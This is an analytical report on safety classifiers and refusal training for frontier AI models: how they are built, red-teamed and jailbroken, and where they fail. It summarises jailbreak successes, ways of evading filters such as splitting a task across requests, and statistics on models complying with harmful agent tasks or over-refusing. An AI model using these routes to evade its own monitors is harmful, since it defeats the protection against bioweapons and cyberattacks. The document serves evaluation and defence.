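The cascade that Kramár and colleagues designed for Google's Gemini does not recheck an attack that its probe confidently scores as harmless. OpenAI's topic check has a similar weakness, but it only has to recognise that a message is about biology or hacking, which should be easier than recognising harm.

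Google has since deployed probes that drew on this research. But the paper covers cyber requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, so it is weak evidence of how Google filters requests to Gemini 4, particularly those about biology.

### Filters for open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The download normally includes any refusal training the developer gave the model, but not the monitors that a company like OpenAI runs on its servers. A business that offers the model to customers has to install its own monitors.

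A business can start with a guard model, a classifier that others can download and reuse. OpenAI released one called gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 and compares Astra's safety reasoner to it. The business writes a policy in ordinary language, and the guard model reads it together with the text it has to judge. The business can then change the policy without retraining the model. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained on their policy did better than a general-purpose model with the policy in its prompt. That result may not apply to gpt-oss-safeguard, because OpenAI trained it specifically to apply written policies.

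Meta's Llama Guard, first released in December 2023, labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe and names the category that applies from a list of harms. Later versions have a category for indiscriminate weapons, which includes biological and chemical ones. A single category is convenient for general moderation, but it is much coarser than the policies Anthropic and OpenAI have developed to separate such weapons from medical research. HaloGuard's list of 2,940 subcategories is more detailed, but it reads only requests, so it can't catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent.

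A guard model only returns a verdict, so the business using it has to build the software that acts on that verdict. This software must hold back or stop the answer in time, which Anthropic's once failed to do during red-teaming. The business also has to test the guard model on its own traffic, since a setting that suits a shopping assistant could make a laboratory's assistant useless. To apply stricter rules to suspicious customers or looser ones to verified researchers, it needs a way to tell them apart, because the guard model receives only text.

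A host could use two of these tools in sequence, with a small classifier to check the topic and a slower model such as gpt-oss-safeguard to judge the remaining cases. This would copy the outline of OpenAI's monitor, but not its training data or private threat taxonomy. The host can also access the open-weight model's activations, so it could train probes on them and run the probes with a library such as Undercurrent. It would probably have to train new probes whenever it changed models, as OpenAI does.

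None of this constrains a person who runs the model privately, because that person controls the software and can leave the filters out.

| System | What it reads | What happens on a flag | Domains | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main monitor on GPT-6 Astra | Messages and activations, then the response | The safety reasoner checks the response and blocks it if it is high risk | Biology, chemistry, cyber | September 2026 |
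| OpenAI, paused streaming for higher-risk uses | Activations | The text pauses until a second check blocks or releases it | Biology, chemistry, cyber | September 2026 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Requests and answers | An Opus model answers, with a notice to the user | Biology, chemistry, cyber, distillation | June to August 2026 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Activations, then a check by a second model | Opus 4.8 answers cyber requests; biology requests have no fallback | Biology, cyber | 2026 |
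| Google DeepMind, research on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Activations from the user's side of the conversation | The probe flags clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model | Cyber | January 2026 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | A written policy and the text to judge | The host decides | Whatever the policy covers | October 2025 |
| Meta, Llama Guard | Requests and answers | The host decides | General moderation, including weapons in later versions | First released December 2023 |

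## How are the classifiers tested, and what have the tests shown?

A provider needs to know how often a classifier makes mistakes on ordinary requests and how well it withstands determined attempts to get past it. No single test measures both well, so OpenAI and Anthropic combine several.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of labelled requests | The share of harmful requests stopped and harmless ones blocked | Attacks and topics that nobody put in the set |
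| Trial run on live traffic, without blocking | How often the classifier would interrupt real users | Harmful conversations that nobody has identified |
| Automated red-teaming | Weaknesses that appear only over a great many attempts | Ideas that the attacking program doesn't come up with |
| Paid bug bounty | What a large and varied group of people can find | Attackers who won't register, and tools that the rules exclude |
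| Outside experts with privileged access | How the safeguards hold up when attackers know more than usual | Attacks that take longer than the contract lasts |
| Government institute | A judgement from people who aren't selling the model | Models that the company doesn't submit |

Fixed test sets are the easiest to repeat. Anthropic ran Fable 5 410 times on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn known browser flaws into working exploits. The cyber classifiers flagged 407 of the runs, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns. But nobody in this test tried to hide the work's purpose from the classifiers. In September, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score on the company's own set of harmful cyber requests, so that set can now show whether a later version is worse but not whether it is better.

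A trial run on live traffic, such as Anthropic's with Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives a good estimate of how often the classifier would interrupt real users, because nearly all traffic is harmless. It doesn't reliably measure how many attacks get through, because someone would have to find those attacks before counting them. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1's filters on real conversations about finding software flaws, after a language model had graded the conversations. They came from traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had flagged, so the sample couldn't include any harmful conversations the probes missed.

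Red-teaming is the only one of these methods that tests the classifier against someone trying to beat it. The results are easier to grade in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic's automated attacker works in a sealed-off environment, where a program can check whether the attacker encrypted the files or took over the target. Checking a biological answer that way would require doing the experiment, so people or other models have to judge the text. This may partly explain why the companies' recent red-teaming reports cover cyberattacks much more than biological ones.

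### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The most useful outside figures on biology come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. It tested Astra with the safeguards on, using a set of requests called BioTIER. OpenAI reports the results alongside those for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| BioTIER result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests designated for refusal that the system refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
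| Benign requests that the system allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra let through about half as many of the requests it should have refused, but it turned away nearly five times as many harmless ones. A stricter threshold would have the same effect, even if the system had become no better at telling the two apart. A rough way to check is to calculate d′, a measure of how far apart two groups of scores lie. It assumes that both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and z converts each percentage into a distance along such a curve:

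d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) + z(share of benign requests allowed)

GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.42 + 2.33 ≈ 2.7

GPT-6 Astra: 0.95 + 1.68 ≈ 2.6

The two values are so close that most of the change seems to come from a stricter setting rather than better accuracy. This is only an indication, because the calculation treats the model and its classifiers as one system with a single score. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of requests, so the margin of error can't be calculated.

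BioTIER counts both full blocks and "soft" refusals, in which the model replies but a jury of other models decides that the reply doesn't really answer the question. The 82.9% is therefore also not the share of requests that the classifiers blocked. Counting soft refusals makes sense if the aim is to measure whether an attacker got help, but a partial answer can contain something useful that the jury doesn't recognise. SecureBio also pointed out, when it tested Sol, that the answers counted as failures aren't all equally serious.

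Even without the classifiers, Astra scored 0.970 on OpenAI's own dual-use biology test. Adding classifiers shouldn't make the system less safe, so the BioTIER figure is probably lower because the two tests use different requests and different standards for which ones the system should refuse. Either figure alone would look more precise than it is.

OpenAI also has a test set for its misuse monitor. It contains borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators want the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen in use. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. OpenAI deliberately made the set difficult, which helps find weaknesses, but a score on it doesn't estimate how much real misuse the monitor catches.

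OpenAI red-teamed Astra and its safeguards together. It replayed old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and searched for new ones. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks or their variations produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI put mitigations in place and is still testing them, but it doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found or how much help Astra gave.

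One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a single A100 for about 23 years. The estimate covers only running Astra, not the models attacking it, so the total was larger. But a search can use a lot of computing power on variations of the same few ideas, so the figure doesn't show how varied the attacks were.

OpenAI's red-teamers could often read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't see. This access makes jailbreaks easier to find, so an outsider might have needed much longer to find the ones OpenAI found. It also makes a failed search stronger evidence that the safeguards resist jailbreaks than a failed search without it.

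Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. They used a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI first assesses how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, then how much of the model's ability survives. A jailbreak that unlocks very little, or leaves the model too impaired to be useful, doesn't meet the criteria, so the teams may have found lesser jailbreaks. OpenAI also doesn't say how many hours they spent, which makes it hard to judge how much their failure shows about the safeguards.

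### Anthropic's tests of Fable 5

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic announced that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. According to the system card, however, the testing was a public contest against Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with similar safeguards. These included the same main classifier but a separate activation probe trained for Opus. Of about 100,000 attempts, two succeeded, each on a single task that was among the simpler and more dual-use ones.

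A private contest against Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions and produced no successful jailbreak of any kind. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks on participants and the contest's short duration limited the number of attempts. In both contests, participants had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. A real attacker might be able to do both.

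Anthropic's own automated attacker doesn't have the second limitation. It is a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training, and it can restart or go back whenever the classifiers block it, for up to 400 turns. Against Fable 5 it completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses. That is reasonable, and the large gap between the models is good evidence that the new filters helped. But the attacker was an older model, and a stronger one might do better.

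Several outside firms also tested the cyber filters, mostly on the Opus stand-in:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier attack to the launch version | A working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
| ALICE | Not given | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
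| Unnamed partner, on Fable 5 itself | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with harmful single-turn requests |

The last result is probably the least informative about a determined attacker, even though it sounds the strongest. Providers are most likely to have prepared for public jailbreaks, and a tester limited to single-turn requests can't respond to a refusal.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests, but did not get a complete exploit from Fable alone or find a universal jailbreak. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. The security company Gray Swan had an automated attacker ask 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. In Anthropic's internal test, which it had revised since June, Fable 5.1 resisted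 the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

### Government tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got further with Fable 5 than most of the private testers. Anthropic gave it the launch version of the cyber filters, and within a few hours its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended the jailbreak to agents, and it sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task. They couldn't reliably get the model through a complete long task in that time. Anthropic released the model while AISI was still working on this.

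Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI's partial success in two or three days doesn't clearly contradict this, since AISI didn't have a reliable jailbreak for long tasks. But it does show that the unnamed partner's 0% result is weak evidence that the classifiers can resist new methods. Thirty known methods had failed on single-turn requests, yet skilled people found one that worked in a few hours. AISI also warned that its results were interim and that it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks, so the time it took isn't a fair way to compare Fable with other systems.

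AISI has a longer record of such tests. Every system it had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to its first trends report, which is described in UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable report finds* (2025). The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. Xander Davies gives times of 10 minutes and 7 hours, probably for the same comparison, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests with frontier companies. He also reports that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Better safeguards seem to come from work on the safeguards themselves, so a provider can't count on a more capable model being more resistant.

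In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply it to the Opus stand-in for Fable 5. The company got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agent tasks, but did not find a universal jailbreak. This test is more informative than one using old public jailbreaks, because the method had worked against strong defences a few months earlier.

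AISI's list of red-teaming posts runs to 23 November 2026 and contains no follow-up on Fable 5's classifiers. Its September post on Astra covers a different problem, attacks that the model carries out without permission. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration, so a company can decline to take part. Anthropic did so in September, when it released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more filters, and private firms ran all the outside tests of its cyber filters that Anthropic reports.

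The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Fable 5's original cyber safeguards and the revised version that Anthropic introduced at the end of June. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has relevant expertise, but its judgement is reported by the company whose product it tested, without any hours, attempts or success rates. It is hard to compare with AISI's findings, which Anthropic published in the institute's own words.

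### What does "none found" prove?

Suppose that every attempt to break a classifier has the same chance of success, p, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures is the one that makes this chance 5%. For a large n, solving for p gives a simple result:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

At 95% confidence, Gray Swan's 100 failed attempts on harmful questions are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The 2,000 failed submissions in the private contest give an upper bound of 0.15%. The 100,000 attempts in the public contest, none of which was a universal jailbreak, give an upper bound of 0.003%, or about one in 33,000.

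These figures are less reassuring than they look, because attempts by the same person usually develop the same idea and so aren't independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the 2,000 submissions came from 20 people who each pursued one approach. The number of independent trials would be closer to 20 than 2,000, and the bound would rise from 0.15% to about 14%. If each of OpenAI's four private teams counts as one trial, the exact bound is 53% (the 3/n shortcut is too crude for so small a number), so their four failures are compatible with half of all such teams succeeding.

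The chance of success can also rise as attackers learn which requests the classifier blocks. In Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025, no attacker fully succeeded until the last two days, so a bound on that chance calculated after the fifth day would have been a poor guide to the rest.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar difference between kinds of automated attack. The researchers tried four families of attack on 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories, most of them outside biology and cybersecurity. Both models resisted most attempts. One family of fixed attacks almost never worked, while attacks that adapted to the model's replies accounted for most of the successes. The average success rate across all four families would therefore depend heavily on how many attempts of each kind the researchers included. AISI similarly warned in November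 2026 that the choice of attack can make tests of AI monitors misleading.

Even an accurate rate for one group of testers wouldn't apply to everyone else. Bounty participants work for a prize within the contest's rules, while a state or criminal group may have more time, better tools and people with different skills. Participants in the bounty for Anthropic's two-stage text classifiers found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme did. An attacker also needs only one universal jailbreak, because it keeps working on new requests until the provider notices and fixes it.

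A null result still shows that the testers, with the access and time they had, didn't find an easy way past the classifiers. It is more convincing if they were skilled, had privileged access, and had already broken similar systems. Anthropic describes a jailbreak as extremely difficult but not impossible, which is about the strongest claim its tests can support.

### Who writes the questions and marks the answers?

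Outsiders can't rerun most of these tests. Neither OpenAI's monitor examples nor Anthropic's full set of offensive tasks is public. Publishing them could help attackers, expose real users' conversations, and let developers train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. But without access to them, outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects a strong classifier or easy questions.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, reviews how transparent and verifiable the card is compared with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. The review can identify missing information, but it can't confirm the card's results because Simula didn't test the models directly.

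A test set also needs harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, because the block rate for harmful requests means little without the rate for similar harmless ones. *ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard on requests about 13 risky compounds and 13 harmless comparison compounds, each worded in 16 ways. Llama Guard blocked 26.0% of the requests about risky compounds and 34.1% of those about harmless ones. With only 13 compounds in each group, this doesn't prove that it blocks requests about harmless compounds more often in general, but there is no sign that it could tell the groups apart. Llama Guard is a general moderation tool, so the result isn't evidence about Anthropic's or OpenAI's specialised filters.

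Models do much of the grading, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. In Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tests, a model labeled which of the real coding sessions were purely defensive, and in BioTIER, a jury of models classifies answers as soft refusals. If the grader and the classifier misclassify a request in the same way, the test counts the error as a correct decision. Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In 2025, AISI published a statistical method for checking how reliable such graders are.

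The results also depend on how the graders' votes are combined. The June study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 counted an attack as successful if at least two of three grader models agreed. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and required at least four of five graders to agree. A stricter rule excludes more doubtful successes but can also exclude real ones. The later version applied its rule to all three target models, which makes the comparison between them fairer.

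The companies that sell the models also choose most of the tests, pay many of the testers and decide what to publish. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself. There is no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak is, so the company has a lot of influence over what counts as one.

Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one consisted of finding and fixing a flaw, which its policy allows. It said that in the other ten, Fable had answered only requests that were acceptable by themselves. Six of those ten produced no working exploit. The testers did get a working exploit in the other four, but a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

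Anthropic reasonably argues that the classifiers didn't fail here, because they had blocked the requests that stated the real objective. But the distinction matters less to a victim, who faces a working exploit whichever model finished it. The best way to find out how much Fable contributed would be to give the same tasks to the weaker model alone. Anthropic expects that the weaker model would do about as well, but it doesn't report having tried this.

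## Why not rely on training the model to refuse?

In refusal training, a developer collects harmful and harmless requests and rewards the model for answering the harmful ones safely and the harmless ones usefully. For biology, OpenAI takes its examples from real use, synthetic conversations and mixtures of the two. It starts from threat scenarios that cover many dangerous agents, and it also trains Astra on attempted jailbreaks. To answer a harmful request safely, the model can refuse outright or help with only the harmless part.

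The same model has to be both helpful and suspicious. Most of its training rewards it for working out what a user wants and providing it, while refusal training teaches it to stop in a small number of cases. Recognising those cases often requires judging the user's purpose, and nearly all the evidence of that purpose comes from the user. A long conversation gives an attacker many chances to influence the judgement. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its theoretical framework, that if training makes a behaviour rarer without removing it completely, some prompt can still bring it out, and that longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely. The proof doesn't show how hard such a prompt is to find.

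Reliable refusals in chat also don't guarantee reliable refusals when the model acts as an agent. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model broke the rules on almost none of the harmful chat requests in its tests, and on 1% to 2% of those where the user tried a jailbreak. It broke them on 30% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. xAI also runs an input filter for chemical and biological requests.

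### What a separate classifier adds

A provider can retrain a separate classifier without changing the main model, which is the most practical argument for using one. Any change to the main model could affect its coding, writing or medical advice, so the provider has to test all of these again. Anthropic took under three weeks to replace one of Fable 5's classifiers in June 2026, which is a little longer than the days supporters sometimes cite but much shorter than the usual gap between models. The argument is weaker for activation probes, which a provider must retrain whenever the main model changes.

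A provider can also make a classifier more or less cautious by moving its threshold, but to make a language model refuse slightly less often, a developer has to change its training or instructions and then measure the effect. A new classifier is easier to test too, because it can score live conversations without acting on them. To find out what a retrained model would have refused, the provider has to generate a second answer to every request.

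Third, classifiers let a provider use one set of weights to serve different users under different rules, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This argument is weaker now that OpenAI has trained two refusal boundaries into Astra and can choose between them. Separate classifiers are still more flexible, because a provider can remove the cyber filter for one customer and the biology filter for another without having planned for either during training.

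This flexibility also weakens the protection against ordinary users. If the model itself refused every request for a penetration test, removing the classifier wouldn't help a verified tester. The model's own refusals therefore have to be looser than the rules for the public, at least in the area that vetted users need, which leaves the classifier as the only real-time barrier to ordinary users there. The two layers can back each other up only on requests that both are supposed to stop.

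### When both layers fail together

How much a classifier adds to the model's own refusals depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly answers 10% of attacks and the classifier misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both fail on 0.5% of attacks (0.10 × 0.05). But if the model also answers every attack that the classifier misses, both fail on 5%, and the model's refusals add nothing to the classifier's protection.

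Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then:

both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 10% and 5%, this comes to about 0.005 + 0.065ρ. One can borrow a realistic value for ρ from their measurements on 15 open-weight models that judged whether factual claims were true. With one kind of probe reading the models' activations, the errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

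| Correlation | Attacks on which both layers fail | Attempts needed for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 139 |
| 0.26 (different families) | 2.2% | 32 |
| 0.36 (same family) | 2.9% | 24 |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 5% | 14 |

The last column assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Even a modest correlation between the layers' errors removes much of the benefit of independence, although two layers still do better than one. The correlations come from true-or-false questions that nobody had designed to fool the models, so they are only a rough guide to misuse. If an attacker searches for prompts that defeat both layers, the errors might overlap more.

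Other research also suggests that a classifier and the model it guards may make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are more alike when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Anthropic's classifiers may have this problem because it builds them from small Claude models to guard larger ones. However, its probes and text classifiers make noticeably different mistakes, so one company can get some variety by using different methods.

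OpenAI trains its biology refusals and classifiers separately so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests, but its published results don't show how well this works. Its jailbreak tests of the model alone and SecureBio's test of the whole system used different requests, so there is no way to calculate how often both layers fail on the same one.

Making either layer more accurate also helps, and may be the more dependable method. In the example, replacing the same-family classifier with one from a different family would reduce joint failures from 2.9% to 2.2%, while keeping it and halving its miss rate would reduce them to 1.9%. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families had a negligible and inconsistent effect on how often both accepted the same false claim, because accuracy varied so much between pairs. Using probes that read activations instead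 of text reduced these shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but entirely because the probes were more accurate.

### How good are refusals without a classifier?

The best evidence for relying on refusal training comes from OpenAI's tests of its models with the classifiers switched off. The table gives the share of adversarial prompts that each model refused.

| Model | High-risk biology | Severe biology | Cyber |
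|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 11.5% | 12.1% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 10.3% | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 73.0% | 87.5% |

The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is very large, but the starting point is artificially low because OpenAI used attacking models to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models. On OpenAI's regular biology test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 out of 1 for safety on the most severe requests, and Astra scored 0.998.

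Astra's high scores are more informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's low ones. Half of the prompts in each set came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, so Astra can't have scored this well just by memorising one attacker's patterns. It also improved in a test where the attacker could respond to Astra's answers over several turns and won if it got one unsafe answer within its allowed number of attempts.

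This weakens an older argument for concentrating on classifiers. When Sharma and colleagues replayed red-teamers' prompts in 2025, refusal training stopped few of the successful attacks and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. Cunningham and colleagues concluded from these results that the whole system's robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. That may no longer be true for a model that resists attacks as well as Astra does.

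However, better refusals don't make the classifier redundant. If a model fails on 2.7% of biological attacks, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 26 fresh attempts. With a classifier that misses 5% of attacks independently, the attacker would need over 500. The classifier helps less if its errors overlap with the model's, and adds nothing if it misses every attack the model fails to refuse. On the cyber prompts, where Astra fails 8.5% of the time, an attacker facing the model alone would have an even chance after about eight attempts. These calculations assume that a fixed set of prompts represents future attacks. OpenAI's red-teamers later found new jailbreaks, so the true failure rates could be higher.

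A model that refuses more reliably also gives some protection when the classifier fails. GPT-5.6 Sol refused very few of these particular biological attacks, so it depended heavily on its other safeguards. Astra would probably refuse most of them even if its classifier failed.

The results for OpenAI's cheaper models suggest that refusal training alone would leave a product range unevenly protected. GPT-6 Luna answered about a quarter of the biological attacks, and OpenAI warns that some of its higher scores may reflect refusing too much, including legitimate requests. Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it refused fewer harmless requests in OpenAI's broader tests. A fair comparison of refusal training and classifiers would run each alone on the same attacks and the same harmless requests. OpenAI's jailbreak test ran attacks on the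 model alone, but it did not include harmless requests or test the classifiers alone.

### Can a small classifier judge a larger model?

Classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they guard, so they may interpret text less accurately. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also argues that external guards can't observe what happens inside the model, and that an attack has already succeeded by the time a guard checks the answer. The second point is mainly about attacks that take control of a model through text it reads. An attack meant to obtain dangerous instructions succeeds only when the user receives them, so a filter on the answer can still stop it.

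Small classifiers wrongly flag a lot of advanced chemistry, and they are most likely to fail on requests that only an expert would recognise as dangerous. But recognising a dangerous answer takes less skill than writing one, and a classifier can specialise in that task. That is probably why Sharma and colleagues' trained classifiers did better than a larger general-purpose model. Cascades partly avoid the problem, as do probes, which use the guarded model's own internal representation of the text.

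A second objection is that an attacker can spread a harmful project over many requests that each look harmless. A classifier that scores one exchange at a time can't detect this, but neither can a model trained to refuse if it sees only one conversation. The better response is to add monitoring that covers more of the user's activity, as OpenAI does with higher-risk accounts, whether the developer uses classifiers, refusal training or both.

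### What theory rules out

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no efficient filter outside the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, that it doesn't have full access to the model's internals, and that certain cryptographic problems can't be solved in less than a set time.

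The assumption about speed is realistic. Ball and colleagues point out that if a filter were as powerful as the model, it would be unclear why anyone should use the model instead of the filter, or how to make the filter itself trustworthy. They also show that even a filter that reads both the prompt and the answer, and has more computing power than the model, will fail in some cases because it is too hard to determine whether an answer will cause harm.

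These existence results show that such models are possible, not that Claude or GPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, and some of their other results require the model to cooperate with the attacker. They reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks, such as a 2016 theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That is a good reason to take the proof seriously, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that someone will break a particular filter. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) claims more than the theorem proves.

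The conclusion that intelligence can't be separated from judgement is the best theoretical reason to put some of the safeguards inside the model. It fits providers' recent use of activation probes, which aren't limited to the model's inputs and outputs. The result about answers matters most when even experts would struggle to recognise the harm. That is probably rare for a novice's questions about a known weapon and more common for original research on a new one.

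*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) calls a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists only when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out whether a text breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on computer programs that would do something harmful when run is undecidable unless there are limits on what the programs can do. For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, and a guard that lets nothing forbidden through blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

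This result is less serious than it sounds, because infinitely many mistakes can still be a tiny share of real traffic, and the proof sets no minimum for the average error. Real models' answers are also limited in length, and with such a limit an exact guard exists in principle, although nobody may know how to build it. The theorem doesn't favour refusal training either. It applies to every computable guard, including a language model, so moving the judgement into the main model doesn't avoid it.

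A low average error isn't enough when someone is trying to cause harm, though. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss each time someone uses the model:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden answer, and λ is the smallest loss such an answer would cause. Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker, 1% of these succeed, and each success costs at least $1 billion. The expected loss is then at least $10 per use, even if the classifier almost never makes a mistake on ordinary traffic.

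They recommend writing policies as tolerated error rates, for a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker, instead of promising that a system will never produce certain outputs. They also note that a monitor can enforce a policy perfectly if the policy forbids a specified set of actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. This could help with agents in cybersecurity, where a provider might forbid any connection to certain systems. It helps much less in biology, where the harmful output is often an explanation.

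*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) also used a mathematical method to look for gaps in three classifiers that its authors had trained to detect toxic language, built from BERT, GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The method checked whether everything in a region representing harmful content would score above the threshold, and it found gaps in every configuration. These were research classifiers for a different subject, and a gap in a mathematical region may not correspond to a sentence that anyone would write. But the result shows that a classifier can score well on a test set and still have gaps that the test missed.

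### Models that anyone can download

The objection hardest to address with classifiers concerns open-weight models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that anyone who downloads a model can remove a classifier that comes with it. They warn that open models may make frontier models' dual-use abilities available a few months after the frontier models come out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) put the lag at six to twelve months.

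Refusal training is included when someone downloads a model's weights, but anyone who wants to remove it can do so quickly. Existing methods for making it harder to remove usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, at negligible cost. Releasing the weights therefore limits what both refusal training and classifiers can achieve, so it isn't a reason to prefer refusal training.

A filter on a hosted model can still delay access to the most dangerous abilities until an open model catches up. A delay of a few months is useful if defenders use it to find and fix software flaws. It is less useful in biology, where developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment can take much longer. Once an open model can give the same help, blocking a request achieves little. Anthropic already reasons this way about finding software flaws.

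### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A third approach is to remove dangerous material before the model learns from it. The three approaches affect different parts of the system.

| | Refusal training | Separate classifier | Filtering the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | How the model behaves | What reaches the user | What the model knows |
| How a provider revises it | Trains the model further | Retrains the classifier | Repeats some or all of the main training |
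| Effect on a downloaded copy | Present, but cheap to remove | Absent or easy to remove | Present, and harder to undo |
| Giving vetted users more help | Needs another setting or model | The provider relaxes the filter | Needs another model, or a source for the missing facts |
| If the user supplies the dangerous information | The model may refuse to use it | The classifier may block the answer | Little protection |

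O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering the training data by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter resembled a classifier cascade. A keyword list cleared over 90% of the documents, and a small classifier could examine the rest, using less than 1% of the computing power that training required. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, about 8% of the main training text.

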